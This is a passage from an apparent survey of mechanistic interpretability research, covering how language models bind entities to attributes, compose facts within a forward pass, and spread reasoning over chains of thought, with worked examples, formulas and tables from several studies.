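Suppose the fourth item in a list is "Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms that could find the answer. With the positional mechanism, the model identifies Tim's position as fourth and retrieves the food or drink at that position. With the lexical mechanism, it finds the item that contains "Tim" and retrieves the food or drink from that item. With the reflexive mechanism, it first obtains a pointer to "tea", meaning information that matches only that word, and then uses it to find "tea" in the text.

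The reflexive mechanism makes sense for the opposite question, "Who loves tea?", though it seems roundabout. Attention in a language model only reaches backwards, so the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", which comes later. A search for the name stored together with "tea" would therefore fail. However, the activation at "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when it processes "tea" in the question and then follow to the name.

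In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the output doesn't reveal which one the model used. The researchers therefore designed pairs of prompts that separate them:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

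They ran the model on the second prompt, saved the activation at the last position, and inserted it at the same place in a run on the first prompt. They chose a layer at which the model has gathered the information it needs to retrieve the answer but has not yet retrieved it. If the saved activation contains the number of Ann's pair, 2, the model should now answer "jam", the second food in the first prompt. If it contains the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the first prompt. If it contains a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the intervention has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

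The model would also answer "pie" if the saved activation already contained the finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod", so the activation must have contained a pointer to a word that was missing from the first prompt. One layer later, after retrieval, the same intervention did make the model give the answer from the second prompt.

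Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. Most tasks used groups of three, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it selected the first or last group. When it selected a group in the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the question asked for the last member of a group, and the reflexive mechanism contributed most when the question asked for the first.

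Some answers matched none of the three mechanisms but clustered around the group that the positional mechanism would have selected. The model apparently represents positions in the middle of a list only roughly. Probes support this, since they easily distinguished the first and last groups from the others but confused those in between, more often in longer lists.

The 20% figure comes from an intervention that makes the three mechanisms point to different answers, which they normally don't, so it doesn't mean that Gemma usually gets the middle of a list wrong. When the researchers made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same answer, Gemma consistently gave that answer.

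### Predicting the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome of such interventions with a formula. Let p, l and r be the numbers of the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The score for the answer in group i is

Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L(l) · [i = l] + w_R(r) · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on group p, and its width σ depends on p. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition in it holds and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore raises the scores of several neighbouring groups, while the other two mechanisms each raise the score of one group. In the example with four pairs, p = 2, l = 1 and r = 3, so "jam" is at the peak of the bell curve, "ale" and "pie" each get a bonus from one of the other two mechanisms, and "tea" gets only the tail of the curve.

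With 20 groups, there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. For each combination, the researchers performed 150 interventions on Gemma 2 2B and averaged the probability that the model gave to each of the 20 possible answers. They used 70% of these averages to fit the weights and the width, and kept 15% for the final test.

They report an agreement of 95% between the formula and the model. This is the Jensen–Shannon similarity between two sets of probabilities P and Q:

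S = 1 − ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) − ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ), where M = (P + Q) / 2

S is 1 when P and Q are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. It isn't the share of answers that the formula predicts correctly. If the model split its probability equally between two answers and a formula put all its probability on one of them, S would still be 0.69. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare averages over 150 prompts, so their result is weak evidence about any single prompt.

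The scores of simpler formulas help to put the 95% in perspective. These are averages over the three kinds of question in the music task:

| Formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position selecting exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Position alone, spread over neighbouring groups | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive without position | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
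| Position alone, selecting exactly one group | 0.44 |

The last row represents the earlier view that models retrieve by order alone, and it scores lower than treating every group as equally likely. Much of that failure comes from assuming that the position is exact, since a blurred position alone scores 0.76. The other two mechanisms account for the rest of the full formula's score. Versions of the full formula fitted to a second task and to Qwen2.5 7B scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

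### Looking back at what a character believes

Retrieval can also take several steps. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models process stories in which two characters may know different things. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. A model that tracks each character's beliefs should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. The researchers mainly analysed Llama 3 70B, and found similar results in a larger Llama model and in Qwen2.5 14B.

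They found one pattern repeatedly, which they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits in the residual stream of an earlier token, next to other information that may be useful later, called the payload. The second copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the later token needs the payload, an attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. They match, so the head attends to the earlier token and brings the payload forward. (An induction head also matches tokens by content, but it doesn't depend on copying the same information to both places.)

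The model needs two lookbacks to retrieve "coffee" as Carla's drink. It first gives each character, container and drink an order number. The activation at "coffee" then contains the numbers of Carla and the cup as an address and the number of the drink as the payload. The question about Carla and the cup supplies pointers that match this address, so the first lookback returns "second drink". The second lookback uses this result as its pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

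The best evidence comes from copying activations between two versions of the story. The researchers wrote a second version that introduced Carla and her cup first and replaced both drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea". They then copied the activation at the last position from this version into a run on the original. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases, because by then the model had retrieved the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both versions. The hypothesis predicts this answer because the activation at that stage contains only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

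The model uses a third lookback when the story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions. It creates an identifier for this relation at the sentence that states it, and later tokens use the identifier to retrieve information about Carla. Prakash and colleagues replaced activations with those from a story in which the characters can see each other. Replacing them only at the sentence worked from layer 10 to 23, and replacing them only at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, only replacing both worked, because replacing either alone left the pointer and the address mismatched. The payload of this lookback may be the order number of the observed character, but stories with two characters aren't enough to confirm that.

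In these stories, the model assembles the answer only when it reaches the question. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a related result for objects that have one colour in reality and another in a painting. A probe at one object's token could read that object's colours only slightly better than a second object's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The model evidently retrieves the colours from the original text rather than maintaining them in a fixed place.

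### Applying a rule to unfamiliar words

Order numbers and pointers work for any name or drink, so they resemble the variables of a computer program. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in a task that requires a general rule. Each prompt contains two complete examples and one incomplete one, as in "cat door cat, sun tree sun, lamp fish". The rule is ABA, so the next word is "lamp". If the rule were ABB, as in "cat door door", the next word would be "fish". The researchers chose the tokens at random so that associations between words would not help. Llama 3 70B answered correctly 95% of the time.

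They propose that three groups of attention heads solve the task in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the last word of each complete example. At the second "cat", they attend to the first "cat" and copy its place in the example instead of its meaning. This marks the word as an A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last words of the complete examples, find that both are As, and predict that another A comes next.
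3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look for the A in the incomplete example and copy the word found there, which is "lamp".

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues compared this prompt with "door cat cat, tree sun sun, fish lamp", which follows ABB but has the same answer, "lamp", and the same final word in each complete example. If the heads represent only words, exchanging their outputs between the prompts should change nothing. If they represent roles, inserting outputs from the second prompt into the first should make the model choose "fish", the second word of the incomplete example. Inserting the outputs of a few heads shifted the model's scores toward "fish". As with the beer in Prakash and colleagues' story, a researcher who expected the intervention only to transfer an answer would not have predicted this.

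The heads were also necessary. As the researchers removed the most important heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least important heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

The symbolic induction heads were mostly the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores correlated at 0.82) and overlapped only slightly with ordinary induction heads (0.13). This partly explains how a model derives a function vector from its examples. For ABA and ABB, at least, it seems to assign roles to the words and then find the pattern in the roles.

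However, the roles are not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contained some information about the particular words. The three steps therefore only approximate what Llama does. Yang and colleagues suggest this leftover information could explain why the subject matter of a problem sometimes affects how well a model reasons, even when it is logically irrelevant.

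### The same rules without language or attention

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences of arbitrary tokens, with one complete example in each prompt. The training data contained no sentences, so what the networks learned cannot depend on grammar or meaning.

To find out whether a network represents the rule independently of the tokens, they recorded the activation z at the last token of the complete example. They averaged it over 1,000 ABA prompts to get e_A and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get e_B. Then, in a new ABA prompt, they made the replacement

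z ← z − e_A + e_B

in every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires. The new prompts contained different tokens, so a high flip rate means that the same direction represents the rule whatever the tokens are.

The flip rate of a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small was close to 0% after training on 200 different examples and 100% after training on 100,000 or more. But the networks trained on few examples also failed on new prompts, so it isn't surprising that they lacked a general representation of the rule. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they reserved some tokens for the role A and others for the role B during training. When every token had a fixed role, the network could solve the task by memorising the roles. It scored close to 100% on new prompts of the same kind, but its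 flip rate was near 0%, compared with 98% when any token could take either role. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that a network uses variables.

Li and Webb also altered the transformer to find out which parts matter. The flip rate stayed at 100% both when they used the same matrix for queries, keys and values and when they gave each position its own MLP weights. It fell to about 90% when they replaced the product of query and key with a small learned network. Finally, they removed attention altogether, leaving a plain MLP that receives the whole sequence as one long vector. This model had a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task.

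They repeated the comparison on a binding task, with sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". The intervention swapped the average activation for questions about the first person with the average for questions about the second, and was tested on names that weren't used to compute the averages. The answer switched to the other person's attribute in 100% of cases in both the transformer and the MLP. The rate fell to 44% when each token could serve only as a name or only as an attribute during training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had just five tokens.

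So variables can form without language and without attention, provided the training data are varied enough to make memorising associations a poor strategy. The MLP may still work differently from a language model. With two pairs, it only needs to represent whether the question concerns the first or the second, and any representation of that distinction that doesn't depend on the names would pass the test. Li and Webb say they don't know how the MLP does this. Even their transformers had only the first of the three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues found in Llama. To apply the rule, the transformers gradually rotated the activations at the last position until the correct token was in the part that determines the output. The same representation of a rule can therefore feed into different mechanisms, and researchers can't assume that an explanation of one network fits another that solves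 the same task.

### Binding objects in pictures

Vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model, also have to bind features to objects when they answer questions about a picture. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that these models use an object's position in the picture much as text-only models use binding IDs. Some attention heads compute the relevant object's position, and others use that position to retrieve the object's features.

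*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traces where the information about place comes from. In the simplest test, a picture shows three coloured squares in a row or a column, and the question asks for the colour of the square on a given side of another. The researchers replaced the activation at the last position with one from a run on a different picture and question. In Qwen2-VL 7B, doing this at layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour in the original picture at the place where the other run's answer was, while doing it from layer 23 made the model name the colour from the other picture. As in the stories about Bob and Carla, the model first determines a place in an order and then retrieves what is there.

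The order of the squares comes mainly from the image encoder. A probe trained on the vectors for the squares could tell which square came first, second or third, and it gave the same result when applied to the strip of background around each square. Swapping the vectors for two squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the strips around them as well made the model name the wrong square. Examining only the vectors for the objects would therefore have missed most of this information. In text, the corresponding information is usually at a single token or a few neighbouring ones, so the pictures were harder to analyse in this respect.

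The language model has a second mechanism, which seems to serve mainly as a backup. Cui and colleagues removed the order of the squares from the encoder's output by taking each square's vectors from a picture in which it stood alone in the middle, and the background vectors from an empty picture. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Exchanging the squares' vectors in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, so the language model had built its own representation of the order there.

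The researchers also used this explanation to correct models' errors about where objects are in photographs of everyday scenes. They strengthened the directions that their probes had found for each place, across the whole picture. This corrected 54% of Qwen2-VL 2B's errors and 40% of Gemma 3 4B's, compared with 13% and 10% for random directions. They chose the strength separately for each photograph, which probably makes these figures somewhat too high, but they still found an improvement when they chose it on one set of photographs and tested it on another.

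### When the explanation has to change

In several of these experiments, the researchers' hypothesis predicted an answer that neither original prompt would have produced, so binding is a poor example of something interpretability methods cannot handle.

The account based on order was convincing for lists of two or three pairs but failed for lists of 20. The problem didn't show up in short lists because order works best for the first and last items, and a list of two has no others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues still describe retrieval as a lookback, but they revise the list of things a pointer can contain.

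The researchers also found that changing a prompt's wording, for instance from "is stored in box B" to "ended up in box B", made no difference. To separate the effect of the number of groups from that of text length, they added filler to shorter lists until they were as long as a list of 20, and found that the number of groups mattered more. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model retained almost no information about position in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may be why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

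The mixture of retrieval mechanisms may also differ between models that seem equally capable. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) aims to establish how the mixture depends on a model's position encoding. It measures the mixture with the ratio P / (L + R), which is the share of answers that follow position divided by the combined share that follow the other two mechanisms. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that training on images shifted models from retrieval by position towards retrieval by content, which is more robust.

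Most of these experiments used only prompts that the model answered correctly, since an intervention is hard to interpret when the original answer is wrong. They therefore explain success on tidy lists and short stories better than they explain mistakes. The work on photographs is an exception. Newer models may also bind entities in ways that nobody has traced. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models keep separate representations of the current and previous entities but make only limited use of the second. The smaller models it examined struggled with a task that seems to require several bindings at one token. Recent frontier models could do the task, but it is not known whether they use the same representations better or have developed a different mechanism.

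## Multi-step inference and composition within a single forward pass

Binding helps a model find facts stated in its prompt. Other prompts require the model to combine facts it learned in training. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" should continue with "Austin", because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. A model could give this answer immediately, without writing "Texas", either by retrieving Texas internally and then looking up its capital or by using a learned direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

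### Finding and replacing Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

The method replaces the model's MLP neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, this second network has a large dictionary of rarely active features, but it learns to predict the outputs of the MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features. Its predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also hold the attention weights at the values the model computed for that prompt. The input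 to any feature t is then a simple sum:

input to t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ

Here s runs over the earlier features, tokens and error terms, aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.5. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows, remove those with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand. They call the result an attribution graph.

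In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and the features that promote capital names then both promote "Austin". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a direct association with Dallas can't explain that answer. Some substitutions of places that aren't US states also worked but required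 a stronger intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Error terms can hide the steps that matter. When a prompt requested malware in scrambled letters, the graph showed almost only error terms at those letters, so the researchers couldn't trace what led Haiku to refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features, although suppressing a feature can determine the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

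### Why a circuit diagram holds for one prompt

InceptionV1's car detector also combines parts, but the weights connecting it to the window and wheel detectors are the same for every photograph. If a photograph has no wheels, the wheel detectors stay inactive, but the circuit diagram doesn't change.

A transformer's MLP weights are fixed in the same way, but attention connects the positions. Through one attention head, a feature at an earlier position contributes

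a × α × m

to a feature at a later one. Here a is the earlier feature's activation, α is the attention weight between the two positions, and m is a number that the head's learned matrices determine for this pair of features. Take a = 3 and m = 2. The contribution is 4.8 if α is 0.8, but only 0.06 if α is 0.01. A connection that decides the answer to one prompt can be practically absent in the next, so an attribution graph describes only the prompt it came from.

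However, the differences between prompts follow a pattern. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of many prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In three language models, no single circuit covered all the prompts, and the circuit changed systematically with the prompt's structure. But the circuits formed clusters, so researchers may need only a few circuit diagrams for such a task.

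Researchers can also look for connections in the weights alone, without choosing a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this for small sums, where features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into one that promotes numbers ending in 5. They found most other connections of this kind hard to understand, partly because their calculation left out attention. The LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* used the weights of one layer of Gemma 2 2B to find connections that run through attention. The connections that determine what a head copies were generally easier to interpret than those that determine where it attends.

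### Explaining where a head attends

Ameisen and colleagues held the attention weights fixed because this makes the contributions simple sums. It also lets researchers first trace what moves between positions and later ask why. For some prompts, the second question is the important one. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the head attended there. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

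Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention score depends on the residual streams at two positions. If an SAE writes one as a sum of features aₖfₖ and the other as a sum of features bₗgₗ, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score ≈ Σₖ Σₗ aₖbₗ(fₖᵀWgₗ)

W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With a hundred active features at each of the two positions, there are 10,000 terms, which the researchers sort by size.

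For "Aunt Sally", they found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they reversed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

In another prompt, the researchers asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted and another group when it didn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of the intermediate step one would expect, in which Haiku retrieves the banana's colour to compare it with "yellow". The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums. An attribution graph with fixed attention would have shown information coming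 from "banana" whether or not the colour fitted, but not how the colour determined which heads carried it.

The method makes some input-dependent connections predictable, because W is fixed and only the features vary. But it explains only the attention scores, and the softmax makes the attention weight at each position depend on the scores at other positions too. Heads can also compensate for one another. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they prevented the other heads from adjusting.

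### Attention in image and language models

Vision transformers compute attention between image patches with the same formula, so their connections change with every image. Input-dependent connections are therefore a property of attention rather than of language modelling.

Language may still make heavier use of them. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on web text. Some were transformers, and others were linear models, which keep a running memory of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. The linear models matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks. But when a prompt stated a person's birth year within 500 tokens of other text, every linear model was worse at retrieving it than the transformers of the same size.

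Fixed connections are useful for language too. Allen-Zhu improved transformers by adding layers that mix each token with the three before it, using the same weights for every text, as a convolutional network does with neighbouring pixels. Attention seems to matter most when the relevant word could be anywhere in the prompt. This evidence is about performance, so it doesn't show whether circuits differ more between two texts than between two pictures.

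### How many facts a model can combine

Texts about Dallas often mention Austin, so a model could associate the two without any composition. In 2024, researchers tried to separate composition from such associations. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without written steps, but could succeed when one of the two was real.

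In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on small transformers they trained from scratch on symbols. Every model learned all the single facts, but the two-step training questions used only some of them. The models could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in two-step training, even if the first had not, but accuracy stayed near chance if the second fact had appeared only on its own.

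In the Dallas example, the lower layers retrieve Texas, and the upper layers must then retrieve its capital. But when the model learns "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a single fact, the lower layers retrieve Austin, and the upper layers learn only to pass it on to the output. Zhang and colleagues tested this account by making the lower and upper layers share weights and running them twice, so the second pass could use the same stored facts as the first. The models then answered every type of question they had failed before. At least in these small models, the failure came from how an ordinary transformer divides work between its layers.

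Models can learn longer chains, but they need much more training data to do so. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" With 20 possible relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for chains of two facts. Chains of three took 200,000, and chains of four took 2 million. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps of the four-fact questions, 20,000 were enough again. The need for more data therefore came mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations. Probes found the intermediate people in successive layers, and the researchers argue that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of steps.

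This orderly sequence may not describe models trained on ordinary text. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted activations from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into new prompts to see which entities the models would name. On questions that combine four facts, Llama's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the question's subject, at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues saw no reversal with two facts. They propose that early layers recall many related entities at once and later layers select among them. But an entity can be readable before the model uses it, so the order alone doesn't rule out a step-by-step calculation.

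Their counts also show how often each model answered a combined question correctly when it knew every fact involved:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

These are real-world questions, so some of the correct answers may come from associations.

Composition can be hard even when the prompt states the facts. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, followed by three statements that each matched another person's birth year to that of one of the first three, and asked for a birth year that took two steps to find. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These were base models, with no fine-tuning for reasoning.

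All the models in these counts and training experiments are much smaller than current frontier models, so the results don't put an upper limit on how many facts a large model can combine. But every transformer has a finite number of layers, which limits the serial computation it can do in a single forward pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper bounds on the longest serial computation that Gemma 3 models can perform before they have to write intermediate steps as readable text.

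### Phrases and nested clauses

"The capital of the state containing Dallas" is a nested phrase, and the California substitution suggests that Haiku first works out "the state containing Dallas" and then applies "capital" to the result. Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence in their small transformers. They replaced the activation for an intermediate entity with one from a different fact about the same entity, which is like replacing "the state containing Dallas" with "the state containing Houston". As training progressed, this replacement left the model's answer unchanged more often, and its accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. The activation evidently came to represent the entity itself, regardless of how the phrase described it.

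Grammatical structure is a separate matter, because a model can represent how words are grouped without working out what the group refers to. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was", but the subject of "was" is "chef". Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of grammatical links between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' activations. They found such a matrix for BERT, and the distances recovered most of the links in new sentences. BERT's activations therefore contain information about nested clauses, whether or not the model uses it.

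Results on the meaning of phrases were weaker. Yu and Ettinger (2020) compared several models' representations of phrases with human judgements of similarity. Once they controlled for shared words, they found little evidence that the models composed phrase meanings beyond encoding the individual words. Both studies examined models much older than Haiku.

A dictionary of features may not show whether a model builds a phrase from its parts. For example, one of Haiku's "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas. The model may represent that combination as a unit, or the dictionary may have merged two features that the model keeps separate, as SAEs sometimes do. Replacing only the state, for example with California, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model combines separate features, the part about law and government should carry over.

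## Reasoning spread over many generated tokens

A single forward pass allows only a limited amount of serial computation, but a model can do more by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and developers now train reasoning models to write them at length. The average response to the mathematics problems studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) was 4,208 tokens long. Each token took its own forward pass, so even a perfect explanation of one pass would account for only one of those tokens.

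### A distribution over traces

Let x be the prompt, r the reasoning, made up of the tokens r₁ to rₙ, and y the answer, which for simplicity is a single token. The model only ever gives probabilities for the next token, so the probability of a particular reasoning text and answer is a product:

p(r, y | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁) × p(y | x, r)

One such reasoning text is called a trace. Many different traces can lead to the same answer, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

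p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

Suppose a model starts with a good plan 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, and reaches the right answer 90% of the time after the good plan and 20% after the bad one. Its overall chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. For a real model, the sum would cover every chain of reasoning it could generate, which is far too many terms to calculate.

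A user normally sees one trace, which may not be typical. *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (2025) reports that repeated runs on the same prompt vary greatly in length. It also describes self-consistency, a common remedy for unreliable answers that samples several traces and takes the most frequent answer. This estimates which answer has the highest total probability across all possible traces, but doesn't explain why.

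### What written steps make possible

Some problems need written steps even in principle. One example is tracking the order of five cups through a long list of rearrangements. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups gives BACDE, and then moving the last cup to the front gives EBACD. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies the mathematical version of this task. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can give the final order for lists of every length without writing intermediate steps.

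The task becomes easy if the model writes down the order after each instruction, because each new order depends only on the previous one and the next instruction. The written tokens enter the network again at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers for every step. Li and colleagues prove that, with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any calculation that a circuit of T simple logic gates can, by computing one gate per step.

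They also trained small transformers on the task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With written steps, even transformers with few layers did well. Training on intermediate orders also gives a model more to learn from, so the researchers trained other transformers to predict those orders without reading them back. These didn't solve the task well, which suggests the benefit comes from reusing the intermediate results.

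The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which is enough for the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs of what transformers can do assume idealised attention and a slightly modified architecture, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers that answer immediately, without written steps, in TC⁰, a class of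 problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

No single forward pass contains the whole calculation for a problem like the cups, so studying passes one at a time will miss how they fit together. Extra passes alone aren't enough for the model. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only a row of dots as long as a solution, and did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots carried no intermediate results back to the first layer.

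### Why single-pass methods fall short

Gradient-based attribution works within a forward pass but stops where the software samples a token. Suppose "so" has a probability of 0.60 and "but" has 0.40. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "so" if the number is below 0.60. If it draws 0.30, the token would switch to "but" only if the probability of "so" fell to 0.30 or lower. The derivative of the chosen token with respect to that probability is therefore zero almost everywhere, although the choice may decide the answer.

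Researchers can partly get around this because the probability of a fixed trace is a product of per-token probabilities, which they can differentiate. By averaging over many traces, they can estimate how a change affects the expected outcome. Reinforcement learning relies on such estimates, but they tend to be noisy.

Researchers can see the effect of an interchange intervention on the next token immediately. But to see its effect on the answer, they must let the model write the rest of its reasoning, and do so many times, because one changed answer could be due to chance.

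Researchers can use less compute by interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at every sentence and measured how much each sentence changed the distribution of answers. By this measure, sentences that perform calculations mattered most. But a sentence that sets up a calculation seems unimportant if the model has to answer before doing the calculation.

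### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues therefore ran the model to a final answer from different points in a trace. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They then compared the two sets of answers.

Suppose the model answers "19" in 80 of 100 continuations that keep a sentence S. In another 100 continuations without S, it replaces S with a sentence of similar meaning in 60 cases and one of different meaning in 40. If the 60 still give "19" 80% of the time and the 40 give it 50% of the time, the overall rate is 68%. Comparing this with the original 80% understates the importance of S, because the model merely reworded S in most cases. Bogdan and colleagues count only the replacements with a different meaning, using a separate model to measure sentence similarity. In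 the example, these replacements lower the rate from 80% to 50%. With 100 and 40 continuations, the standard error of this difference is about 9 percentage points, so the 30-point drop is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers express the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also works when there are more than two possible answers:

D = Σₐ p(a without S) × ln [p(a without S) / p(a with S)]

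If every other answer counts as "not 19", then

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

A sentence that makes no difference has a D of 0.

### Sentences that set the direction

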